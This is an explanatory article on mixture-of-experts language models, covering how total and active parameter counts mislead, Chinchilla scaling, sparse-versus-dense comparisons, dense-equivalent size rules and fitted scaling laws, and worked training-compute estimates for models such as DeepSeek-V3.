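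The comparison with synapses adds nothing to the claim. At 2 bytes each, 174 trillion parameters take up 348 terabytes, and a machine with that much memory can fill it with random numbers. Without a long training run, the parameter count reflects only the machine's memory capacity.

### GLaM, a claim that holds up

GLaM has a smaller total than Switch-C but about 64 times as many active parameters. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives both counts, 1.2 trillion total and 96.6 billion active, along with the token count and the model's dimensions. Half of the model's 64 layers have 64 experts each, and every token uses two of the experts in each of those layers. Calculating the active count from the dimensions also gives 96.6 billion, of which only 34 billion is in experts. Attention and the ordinary feed-forward blocks hold most of the rest.

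Du and colleagues also tested GLaM, the model they announced, on 29 of the benchmarks that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. With no worked examples in the prompt, GLaM averaged 62.7 and GPT-3 averaged 56.9. With one example the scores were 65.5 and 61.6, and with several they were 68.1 and 65.2. GLaM needed about half as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3.

Part of the advantage could have come from data, since GLaM trained on twice as many tokens as GPT-3 and on carefully filtered text. But two other results suggest that data wasn't the whole explanation. GLaM was already ahead in four of six test settings after 280 billion tokens, slightly fewer than GPT-3's 300 billion. When the team trained sparse and dense models on the same data, the larger sparse models also beat dense ones that did a similar amount of arithmetic per token.

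GLaM's training used about a third as much energy as GPT-3's, but part of the saving came from newer chips and software, according to the paper.

### "Ten times GPT-3"

WuDao 2.0 got the most attention for its size and has the least public documentation of the six. BAAI announced it on June 1, 2021, with demonstrations of writing and image generation. Du (2021), reporting for the technology site PingWest, wrote that the lab called it "the world's largest ever" and that it had 150 billion more parameters than Google's Switch model and ten times as many as GPT-3. Du also warned that the numbers give an incomplete picture.

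Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* called WuDao "a full ten times larger" than GPT-3. It also described the model as trained "on 1.75 trillion parameters", a common mistake, since developers train models on tokens. WuDao's creators themselves make the tenfold comparison, according to a feature from Tsinghua University, where project leader Jie Tang is a professor.

WuDao does store ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. But GPT-3 is dense, and BAAI appears not to have published WuDao's active count. WuDao was built with FastMoE, software for mixture-of-experts models, so its active count was presumably much lower than its total, but we can't tell from the total how much lower. The active count would be under 2 billion, about 1% of GPT-3's, if WuDao had Switch-C's ratio of active to total parameters, and about 140 billion, or 80% of GPT-3's, if it had GLaM's.

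Google's papers gave readers the figures they needed to avoid this problem. The GLaM paper advertises a model "approximately 7x larger than GPT-3", but it also lists both models' active parameters in a table. *Switch Transformers* lists FLOP per sequence beside the parameter counts. Even specialists could get a parameter count wrong, though. Lin and colleagues at one point state GPT-3's size as 1,750 billion parameters, ten times the real figure.

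### Why the race stopped

No developer announced an end to the race, so we have to infer some of the reasons it ended. It probably ended in part because researchers changed their minds about how to divide training compute between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice and trained most of the large dense models of 2020 and 2021 on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

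Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, redid the analysis at Google DeepMind (then DeepMind) with more than 400 models. One of their three methods fitted a formula for the loss, the model's error in predicting text:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the errors from having too few parameters and too little data. Compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so on a fixed budget, a model with more parameters must train on fewer tokens. The best balance reduces both errors together. All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, so ten times the compute should go toward about three times as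 many of each.

The two studies differed partly because of the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower this rate on a schedule during training. Kaplan's team used one schedule length for every run, so shorter runs stopped before the rate had come down and looked worse than they should have. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run.

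DeepMind then tested the prediction against Gopher, its largest dense model, which had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, the team trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%. It also outperformed GPT-3 and a dense model with 530 billion parameters on most of the tasks the team compared them on. This is strong evidence for the prediction, although it rests on a single pair of large training runs.

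The finding is often shortened to 20 tokens per parameter. By the paper's projections, a dense model with 1 trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens and 221 times Gopher's compute. One with 10 trillion would need 216 trillion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model for much longer.

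Hoffmann and colleagues derived their rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter from dense models. It doesn't transfer directly to sparse ones, so it doesn't show that the sparse record models were all trained on too little data. Measured against active parameters, Switch-C had over 300 tokens per parameter, while GLaM had 6 and GPT-3 had 1.7. After Chinchilla, readers could no longer take a high parameter count alone as a sign of progress, because a high count with few training tokens looked like a poor use of compute.

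Adding experts also brought diminishing returns. In GShard's 12-layer models, going from 128 to 512 experts per layer raised the average translation score by 3.3 points, and going from 512 to 2,048 raised it by only 1.3. Du and colleagues note that a sparse model is expensive to serve when few people are using it.

BaGuaLu's successor puts less emphasis on model size. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) describes training software tested on up to 12,288 GPUs. One of its main tests trains a model with 30 billion active parameters and 423 billion in total, and that total is about 1/400 of the size BaGuaLu advertised. The paper's main measures are speed and the share of the chips' capacity that does useful work.

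### The trillion-parameter models of 2025 and 2026

Trillion-parameter models returned in 2025, this time as working products with downloadable weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, with 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since updated) reports that K2.5, released in January 2026, has the same total and active sizes and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. Moonshot also sells access to the models through a coding tool, Kimi Code.

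DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion, stores about as many parameters as Switch-C but uses more than 30 times as many per token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active, according to the reference list in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). Moonshot's later K3.1 Pro is about the same size. Mistral AI released its own trillion-parameter model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026.

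K2, V4-Pro and K3 look quite different from most earlier record holders. Their sparsity ratios are 31, 33 and 27 respectively, compared with about 1,000 for Switch-C. GLaM, with a ratio of 12, is the only record model from 2020 to 2022 known to have a comparable number of active parameters, and K3 has only slightly more than GLaM.

The gap in training data is just as large. K2.5 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 25 times GLaM's 600 billion, or about 470 tokens per active parameter and 15 per total parameter. Sparsity made training on this much data practical. Training uses roughly six FLOP per active parameter per token, so K2.5's 15 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a dense trillion-parameter model would need more than 40 times as much.

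Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model and try it, so it is easy to check whether the developers finished training it. DeepSeek also published its own test results for its base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. V4-Pro scored 73.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 68.3 for the much smaller V4-Flash and 65.5 for the older V3.2.

Those scores also show that total parameter count is a poor way to rank even fully trained models. V3.2 has more total and active parameters than V4-Flash but scores worse. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* likewise reports that that smaller model performs about as well as V4-Pro.

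The old comparison with GPT-3 is more informative when it includes the other numbers. The table below gives each value as a multiple of GPT-3's, and the last column is a rough measure of the amount of arithmetic done in training.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Active × tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-C, at 500,000 steps | 9.0 | 0.009 | 1.7 | 0.014 |
| GLaM | 6.9 | 0.55 | 2 | 1.1 |
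| Kimi K2.5 | 5.7 | 0.18 | 50 | 9.1 |

K2.5's training on 15 trillion tokens took over 600 times as much arithmetic as Switch-C's training, not counting K2's earlier training. A headline based on the first column would still rank Switch-C highest and K2.5 lowest.

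## Comparing a sparse model with a dense one

The claim "this sparse model beats a dense model of the same size" can mean at least five things, and which model performs better often depends on the meaning the writer intends.

| What is equal | Question the comparison answers | Which usually does better |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Which design makes better use of what it stores? | Probably dense with equal training tokens, often sparse with equal training compute |
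| Active parameters | Do extra experts help if the arithmetic per token stays the same? | Sparse |
| Training compute | Which design should a developer train on a fixed budget? | Sparse, if memory is no obstacle |
| Memory | Which model should run on a given machine? | Depends on the training budget |
| Serving cost | Which model gives better answers for the money? | Depends on hardware and traffic |

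A sparse model and a dense one that match on some measures will differ on others. If they have the same number of active parameters and train on the same number of tokens, the sparse model needs more memory. If they have the same total parameters and training compute, the sparse model trains on more text. *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs* (2025) therefore argues for considering model size, compute and data together. According to the research group Epoch AI, a sparse model is cheaper to serve than a dense model with the same total parameters, but more expensive than one with the same number of active parameters.

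Developers can compare models by whichever parameter count makes theirs look better, and the chart will be accurate either way. When test scores are plotted against active parameters, gpt-oss-120b looks remarkably efficient because it sits next to dense models with 5 billion parameters, but when they are plotted against total parameters, it sits next to models with 117 billion.

### A comparison with more than one winner

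*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group, reports an unusually clean comparison. The team trained a sparse model, Ling-mini-beta, and a dense one on the same trillion tokens, and their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. The table adds estimates of compute and memory, calculated from the models' published dimensions.

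| Measure | Ling-mini-beta | Dense model | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on 34 tests | 45.5 | 44.0 | Sparse, narrowly |
| Active parameters | 0.85 billion | 6.1 billion | Sparse |
| Training compute | 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | Sparse |
| Total parameters | 17.5 billion | 6.1 billion | Dense |
| Memory for weights at 16 bits | 35 GB | 12 GB | Dense |
| Attention data kept per token | 41 KB | 115 KB | Sparse |

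Tian and colleagues call the sparse model "small yet powerful" and stress that it has about a seventh of the dense model's active parameters. Active parameters are the right measure for someone paying for the training run. For someone with a 24 GB graphics card, total parameters matter. The sparse model has nearly three times as many as the dense one, and at 16 bits per parameter only the dense model fits on the card.

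The dense model's memory advantage of about 23 GB shrinks as a server holds more tokens of conversation, because the dense model stores more attention data for each one. Beyond roughly 310,000 tokens, or about 38 conversations at the models' maximum length of 8,000 tokens, the sparse model uses less memory. The dense model is therefore the better choice on memory for a single user, but it might not be for a busy server.

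The models' scores are about equal overall but differ by task. The dense model scored 48.0 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, against 35.7 for the sparse one. The sparse model did better on several other reasoning and mathematics tests, and about a third of its overall lead came from a single coding test.

The team didn't train a dense model with the same total as Ling-mini-beta, 17.5 billion parameters. Trained on the same trillion tokens, such a model would have used about 20 times as much compute and would very likely have performed better. With the same compute, it would have seen only 49 billion tokens, fewer than three per parameter, and would probably have performed worse. A comparison at equal total parameters is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer says what else was equal, such as training tokens or compute.

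### Dense-equivalent size and the geometric-mean rule

People who want a single number often ask for a sparse model's dense-equivalent size: the size of a dense model expected to perform as well. The most common shortcut is the geometric mean of the two counts:

dense-equivalent size = √(total × active)

| Model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Geometric mean (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
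| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 | 12.9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 158 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 | 5.1 | 24 |

The same rule can be written as active × √(sparsity ratio). A model with 16 times as many total parameters as active ones should match a dense model with four times its active count, whatever its absolute size. The rule assumes that increasing either count by a given percentage improves the model equally.

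The rule seems to have spread through forums and online calculators, without a published derivation. A Hacker News commenter, coder543, says that it is years old, frequently quoted on Reddit and no longer relevant. This is weak evidence about the rule's origin, but the doubt about its relevance is reasonable. Developers have changed the number and size of experts and the length of training, and the rule includes none of these factors.

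Few direct tests of the rule exist, and their results conflict. Tian and colleagues cite DeepSeekMoE, an early DeepSeek model with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters, as comparable to a dense model with 7 billion. The rule gives 6.7 billion, which is close. For Ling-mini-beta, the rule gives 3.9 billion, but the model matched a dense one with 6.1 billion.

At best, the rule estimates how large a dense model would have to be to match a sparse one if the same developer trained both in the same way. Two models with similar estimates may not perform alike. For example, the rule gives Mixtral and gpt-oss-120b almost the same dense-equivalent size, but they were released in different years and trained on different data.

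### Laws fitted to experiments

A better approach is to train many small models and fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from quantities such as model size and training tokens. Liew and colleagues note that studies of sparse models disagree on much but agree that total parameters, active parameters or both matter most. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team held fixed.

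Clark, de las Casas and colleagues published the earliest of the four laws here in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022). *Parameters vs FLOPs*, led by Apple researchers, followed in January 2025. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues published *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* that February, and the Ling team published its paper in July.

| Study | Range tested | Held fixed | Main number |
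|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 168 models, up to 200 billion total parameters | 130 billion training tokens | Experts stop helping at 937 billion active parameters, at best |
| *Parameters vs FLOPs* | 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP, with 0 to 98% of experts inactive | Compute, then compute and total size | At 10²¹ FLOP, the best active size is 2.9 billion for a dense model and 1.3 billion with 95% of experts inactive |
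| Ludziejewski and colleagues | Over 280 models, up to 5 billion total | Compute, then compute and memory | With equal totals, a model with up to 8 experts beats a dense one if it gets proportionally more tokens |
| Tian and colleagues | Over 300 models, up to 28 billion total | Compute | Over 7 times less compute for the same loss, at 10²² FLOP |

**Fixed tokens.** Clark and colleagues fitted this law:

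log loss = *a* log *N* + *b* log *Ê* + *c* log *N* log *Ê* + *d*

*N* is the active parameter count and *Ê* is the number of experts per layer, adjusted so that the gains from adding experts level off when there are many. The fitted *a* and *b* are negative, so more active parameters and more experts both reduce the loss. But because *c* is positive, adding experts helps less as the model grows. The team found a sparse model's "effective parameter count" by solving for the size of the dense model with the same predicted loss.

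Using the scaling law's coefficients for the best of the three routing methods, a model with 64 experts and 100 million active parameters is equivalent to a dense model about 4.6 times that size. The factor falls to 3.1 at 1 billion active parameters and 2.1 at 10 billion. These models had experts in every other layer, so their total parameter counts would be roughly 22 times their active counts. The geometric mean of the total and active counts therefore gives a factor of about 4.7 at every size, which is close to the law's factor at 100 million active parameters but more than twice its factor at 10 billion.

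The law predicts no gain from experts beyond 937 billion active parameters with the best method, and beyond about 85 billion with the other two. Clark and colleagues warned that these limits depend heavily on the number of training tokens. Training a 937-billion-parameter model on 130 billion tokens would mean one token for every seven parameters, whereas the Chinchilla rule is about 20 tokens per parameter. Tian and colleagues argue that the fixed token count made the comparison unfair, because sparse models do best with fewer active parameters and more tokens. I think the fixed token count largely explains why later studies didn't find the same limit.

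**Fixed compute.** *Parameters vs FLOPs* adds sparsity to the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for dense models:

loss = *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β + *c*/(1 − *S*)^λ + *d*/((1 − *S*)^δ × *N*^γ) + *e*

*N* is the total parameter count, *D* is the number of training tokens and *S* is the share of experts that are inactive. The third term shrinks as sparsity rises because the fitted λ is negative. In the fourth term, δ and γ are both about 0.16, so the term depends on *N* × (1 − *S*), which is roughly the active parameter count. The law therefore includes separate effects for total and active parameters.

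With no limit on memory, more sparsity always reduced the loss. With a training budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the best dense model has 2.9 billion parameters and is trained on about 57 billion tokens. With 95% of experts inactive, the best model has 21.2 billion total parameters, 1.3 billion of them active, and is trained on about 128 billion tokens. The sparse model has about seven times as many parameters, does less than half the arithmetic per token and is trained on more than twice as many tokens.

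The answer changes when the total is fixed as well as the compute, because past some level of sparsity a model has too few active parameters and gets worse. For models with up to about 500 million total parameters, the best choice was usually dense. The paper contradicts itself on how the best sparsity changes when the compute budget grows and the total stays the same. It rises according to the main text but generally falls according to an appendix.

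**Fixed memory.** The work of Ludziejewski and colleagues supports the appendix. Their law has the same two main parts as the dense formula, one for size and one for data, but lets the number of experts change both:

loss = *a* *Ê*^δ *N*^(α + γ ln *Ê*) + *b* *Ê*^ω *D*^(β + ζ ln *Ê*) + *c*

*N* is again the active count. Each token uses one expert per layer, so a model with only one expert per layer is dense. The team used this law to calculate the best number of experts for three common amounts of chip memory, assuming 16-bit weights and stored attention data for 16,000 tokens.

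| Training compute (FLOP) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

A small budget isn't enough to train a dense model that fills the memory, so it makes sense to fill it with experts instead. With a large budget, the number of active parameters becomes the constraint, and the dense model performs better. The bottom rows are extrapolations far beyond the models the team trained, and the team is wary of predictions for models with very many tokens per parameter.

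In the team's direct test, models with two and four experts reached a lower loss than a dense model with the same total parameters (1.1 billion) and the same training compute. The team's simpler rule of thumb is to train a model with *E* experts on *E* times as many tokens as the dense model, but this doesn't keep compute equal. The four-expert model does 61% less arithmetic per token, so training it on four times as many tokens takes about 1.6 times the compute.

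**Efficiency leverage.** Tian and colleagues skip the loss and fit the quantity that most people want, the compute a dense model needs divided by the compute a sparse model needs to reach the same loss. They call it efficiency leverage (EL), and others call it a compute multiplier. If both models train on the same number of tokens, it is approximately the dense-equivalent size divided by the active size. Their law is:

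EL = *Â*^(*a* + *d* log *C* + β log *G* + γ (log *G*)²)

*Â* is the share of experts that are active, with a slight adjustment, *C* is training compute, and *G* measures how finely the developer has divided the experts. The exponent is negative, so activating a smaller share gives a higher multiplier. The best *G* was around 12, meaning many small experts, though uneven routing shifted the optimum towards fewer, larger ones.

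The team fitted the law to cases with a multiplier below 6 and found that it also predicted higher multipliers well. Ling-mini-beta was the larger test, and its ratio of 6.1 to 0.85, or 7.2, agrees with the prediction of over 7. This test compared only one pair of models, but the team made the prediction before training them.

### Why the compute multiplier isn't a constant

The multiplier depends first on sparsity. The table below shows how much compute a dense model would need to match each model's loss. The model sizes are the best that *Parameters vs FLOPs* found for 10²⁰ FLOP, and the losses are calculated from the fitted law. The geometric-mean column is the square root of the ratio of total to active parameters.

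| Experts inactive | Total ÷ active | Multiplier from the geometric mean | Multiplier from the fitted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 14.7 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

The geometric mean is about a fifth to a quarter too low here, but it matches the general trend, in which multiplying the sparsity ratio by four or five roughly doubles the gain.

The multiplier also grows with training compute. With 3.1% of experts active and *G* at 12, the Ling team's coefficients give a multiplier of about 4.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 5.7 at 10²¹ and 7.2 at 10²². A claim such as "sparsity gives a 5x boost" is therefore incomplete without the sparsity and the training compute.

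A sparse model takes much less arithmetic to train than a matching dense model, but about as much text. In the last row of the table, the sparse model trains on about 49 billion tokens and the dense model on about 46 billion. Nearly all of the fivefold reduction in arithmetic comes from having fewer active parameters. A developer who uses the freed computation to train a better sparse model will need more text, and may not get the full benefit if they have run out of new text.

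Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, sparse and dense models with the same loss did about equally well on language understanding and world knowledge, but denser models did better on reading comprehension, possibly because they do more arithmetic per token. Sparse models might make up some of this difference by writing out longer reasoning. In a small test on school mathematics problems, one sparse model gained more accuracy per extra word than dense models with similar active parameter counts. The dense-equivalent size could also be different for recalling facts, which depends more on total parameters.

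All these multipliers count theoretical FLOP. They leave out the time chips spend moving experts and tokens around, so the saving in money or days is probably smaller.

Estimates of dense-equivalent size are very uncertain for large models. For DeepSeek-V3, which took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the geometric mean gives 158 billion parameters, the law from Clark and colleagues gives about 60 billion if we treat the model as using one expert in 29, and the Ling team's law gives about 440 billion. This applies both laws far outside the conditions they were tested in, and the first describes models trained on less than a hundredth as many tokens. I'd trust the direction of the Ling result more because it accounts for longer training, but I wouldn't quote any of the three figures without naming the method.

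## Calculating training compute for a published sparse model

The dense-equivalent size of a sparse model is mostly guesswork, but its training compute is fairly easy to calculate if the developer publishes two numbers, the active parameters *N* and the training tokens *D*:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

The estimate of about 6*N* FLOP of training compute per token comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020). The paper's models were dense, so their total and active parameter counts were the same. For a sparse model, *N* has to be the number of active parameters.

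### Where the 6 comes from

Nearly all of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. When a token passes through the model, the chip multiplies each active weight by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. These two operations make 2 FLOP per active weight. Generating text needs only this forward pass.

Training also needs a backward pass. The training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error. How To Scale Your Model shows that this requires two more multiplications of the same size for every matrix, one to find how to change its weights and one to pass the error signal back to the previous layer. Each multiplication takes 2 FLOP per weight, so the backward pass takes 4, and the forward and backward passes together take 6.

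When the router doesn't choose an expert for a token, that expert adds nothing to the token's training compute. The token never passes through the expert, so there is no forward computation, and the expert didn't affect the prediction, so there is no error to trace back through it. All the experts still learn over a full run because different tokens go to different experts. In DeepSeek-V3, the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, so each expert trains on an average of one token in 32, or about 460 billion of the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens. Adding up the work of all 256 experts gives the same total as counting 8 experts for every token.

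Only the update involves every stored parameter, because that is when the program applies the changes it has calculated. It happens once per training step, which covered about 63 million tokens in DeepSeek-V3's training. Even at 20 operations per parameter, the update adds only about a millionth to the step's arithmetic.

Authors also differ on whether *N* includes embeddings. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan's team excluded them, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. For estimating arithmetic, it is better to exclude the input embedding table and include the output matrix, though the choice makes little difference in a large model.

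### DeepSeek-V3, counted from its parameters

DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024 but is still a good model to practise on. *DeepSeek-V3*, a series of performance analyses, calls it an unusually clean example of a mixture-of-experts model and notes that the industry benchmark MLPerf has adopted it as a pretraining test. It has 37 billion active parameters:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

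Using the 671 billion total parameters by mistake gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high. The estimate is always too high by the ratio of total to active parameters, so the error grows as models get sparser.

### The same model, counted from its chips

A second method ignores the model and looks at the hardware:

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Peak FLOP/s is the most arithmetic a chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into useful model arithmetic. DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining on H800s. The H800 is a version of NVIDIA's H100 that, according to Zhao and colleagues, has slower links between chips and less 64-bit performance, neither of which affects its 16-bit peak. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*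 (2025) use 989 trillion FLOP/s as the H100's peak. At that rate without a pause, DeepSeek's chips would have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate from the parameter count is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 35%.

This figure is believable. *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's model database, gives 30 to 50% as the typical range for large training runs.

DeepSeek also measured its own utilisation, and Zhao and colleagues report two values, 39% and 44%. These are consistent with the 35%, because all three figures describe the same run and differ only in how much of the attention arithmetic they include. Each token attends only to earlier tokens, so half of the grid of token pairs is empty. Some engineers count the whole grid, which gives 44%, and others count only the half in use, which gives 39%. The 6*ND* rule leaves the grid out entirely, which gives 35%.

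| Arithmetic counted | FLOP per token (billions) | Pretraining total (FLOP) | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters | 222 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 17% |
| With the half of the attention grid in use | 250 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 39% | 19% |
| With the whole attention grid | 280 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 44% | 22% |

The last column uses the chip's peak for 8-bit numbers because DeepSeek did much of its training arithmetic with them. That peak is twice as high, at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, so dividing by it halves the utilisation. A figure of 17% is correct, but readers can't interpret it unless the writer says which peak it uses.

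Multiplying the usual 30 to 50% utilization by the 8-bit peak gives an answer that is too high, because that range comes mostly from runs measured against the 16-bit peak. An estimate in *artemium's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, multiplies an 8-bit rate of 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the H800 by 2.8 million GPU-hours and an assumed 40% utilization. The result is 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1.7 times the figure calculated from the parameters. Using the full 8-bit peak would have given 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

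The peak FLOP/s figures on chip datasheets can also mislead. *How fast can an LLM go?* notes that the headline figures are always "with sparsity", a chip feature that skips weights in a fixed pattern of zeros and has nothing to do with experts. Hardly anyone uses this feature in training, so the headline figure should be halved. The mistake is easy to miss for the H100, because 1,979 teraFLOP/s is both its 8-bit peak without sparsity and its 16-bit peak with sparsity.

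Unit errors are another problem. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, includes the claim that DeepSeek-V3 took "2,788M" chip-hours. The correct figure for the full training is 2.788 million, a thousandth of that. The automated checker caught the error, but a human annotator had marked the claim as correct. Dividing by the number of chips would have exposed it, because 2,788 million chip-hours on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would take 155 years instead of 57 days.

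### What the rule leaves out

The 6*ND* rule estimates the compute for training one model for a single pass over its training text. It leaves out some of the arithmetic in that run and all compute used before and after it.

| Left out | How to estimate it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between tokens | Grows in proportion to context length | 14% for DeepSeek-V3 at 4,096 tokens |
| Prediction modules | 6 × the module's active parameters, per token | About 4% for DeepSeek-V3 |
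| Recomputed activations | Up to 2 FLOP per active parameter per token | Up to 33%, but normally not counted |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × active parameters per token written, 6 more per token trained on | About 5% of chip-hours for DeepSeek-R1, possibly far more for newer models |
| Synthetic data | 2 × the writing model's active parameters, per token written | About 25% for phi-4 |
| Distillation | 2 × the teacher's active parameters per token, plus the teacher's own training | Can exceed the student's whole training |
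| An earlier model | All of its training compute | About 95% of chip-hours for DeepSeek-R1 |

The table of utilisation figures is enough to work out attention's share of the compute. Counting the whole attention grid instead of half of it adds 30 billion FLOP per token, so the half in use must also account for about 30 billion. Subtracting this from 250 billion leaves 220 billion, which is 6 times the 36.6 billion active parameters, excluding the input embedding table. This agreement is a good sign that both the parameter count and DeepSeek's accounting are right.

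Attention adds proportionally more compute to a sparse model than to a dense one. How To Scale Your Model estimates that in a typical dense model, computing attention between all pairs of tokens adds a fraction of the other arithmetic equal to the context length divided by 8 times the model's width. This gives 7% for a dense model as wide as DeepSeek-V3, reading 4,096 tokens at a time. On the same basis, the figure for DeepSeek-V3 itself is 28%, because experts reduce the arithmetic in the feed-forward blocks but not in attention, and because its attention heads are unusually large. For the older DeepSeek-V2, with 21 billion active parameters, Zhao and colleagues report 155 billion FLOP per token, 23% more than the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter. For the dense Llama 3.1 405B, the difference is under 1%.

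Some newer designs use less compute for attention. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a sparse model in which only one layer in six attends to the whole text, while the others attend only to the last 512 tokens. Based on the published dimensions, attention would add about 4% to training compute at a context of 4,096 tokens.

Attention's share of compute can be very large at longer contexts. At 32,768 tokens, DeepSeek-V3's attention would take about 240 billion FLOP per token, more than the rest of the model combined. But developers usually train on short passages first and extend the context at the end, with comparatively few tokens. DeepSeek used 0.12 million chip-hours for everything after pretraining, mostly for this extension, compared with 2.66 million for pretraining, so the later stages added less than 5%.

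DeepSeek-V3's module for predicting an extra token stores about 14 billion parameters, but it is also sparse. Based on the layer sizes from Zhang and Su, each token uses 0.19 billion parameters in the module's attention, 0.40 billion in its nine active experts and 0.10 billion in the matrix connecting it to the main network. The module also reuses the 0.93-billion-parameter output matrix. The total is 1.6 billion parameters, or about 10 billion FLOP per token. DeepSeek's figure of 250 billion FLOP per token appears to exclude the module, since the main network and attention already account for the full amount.

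**Recomputed activations.** The backward pass needs the intermediate results (activations) from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard some and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the entire forward pass would raise training compute from 6 to 8 FLOP per weight, but the repeat takes much less compute if the program keeps the outputs of the main matrix multiplications. Estimates of training compute normally exclude recomputation because it saves memory without improving the model. It matters mainly when a developer reports how busy its chips were instead of how much useful arithmetic they did, because the hardware method will then overestimate training compute by up to a third.

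During **reinforcement learning**, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the good ones. Writing takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and training on the answers takes the usual 6. If a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 wrote a trillion tokens, the writing would take 7 × 10²² FLOP. Training on all of them would take another 2.2 × 10²³, for a total of about 9% of V3's pretraining compute. Answers that the developer discards still take compute to write.

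*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the chip-hours DeepSeek used to make two reasoning models from V3. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, and R1 took about 80 hours on the same number. Preparing example answers took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to 147,000, or 5% of V3's 2.79 million. The share of FLOP was probably smaller, because a chip generating one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its utilisation is lower than in pretraining.

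The 101,000 chip-hours are too few for a higher estimate from Epoch AI, which put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at a fifth of V3's pretraining compute in a newsletter post written with policy staff at Google DeepMind. A fifth would be about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would require each chip to average 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. No real run comes close to that rate, which is nearly twice the chip's 16-bit peak and over 90% of its 8-bit peak.

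The low share for R1 isn't a reliable guide to models from 2026. The same post estimates that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, and could soon make up most of the total. A developer's pretraining token count therefore no longer gives a reliable upper limit on training compute.

**Synthetic data and distillation.** If another model generated some of the training text, the compute used to generate it is 2 × that model's active parameters × the number of tokens generated. This adds a third to the 6*ND* figure if the generating model has as many active parameters as the new model and generated all of the text. If it has ten times as many, it adds more than three times the 6*ND* figure. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data added about 25% for Microsoft's phi-4, which it describes as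 an extreme case.

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to match a larger teacher's scores for every possible next token, so the teacher has to process the training text as well. Suppose a student with 5 billion active parameters learns from a teacher the size of DeepSeek-V3. Training the student takes 30 billion FLOP per token, and running the teacher takes another 74 billion. The compute used to train the teacher is additional. Epoch AI estimates that training DistilBERT, an early distilled model, took just 3% of the compute used to train its teacher.

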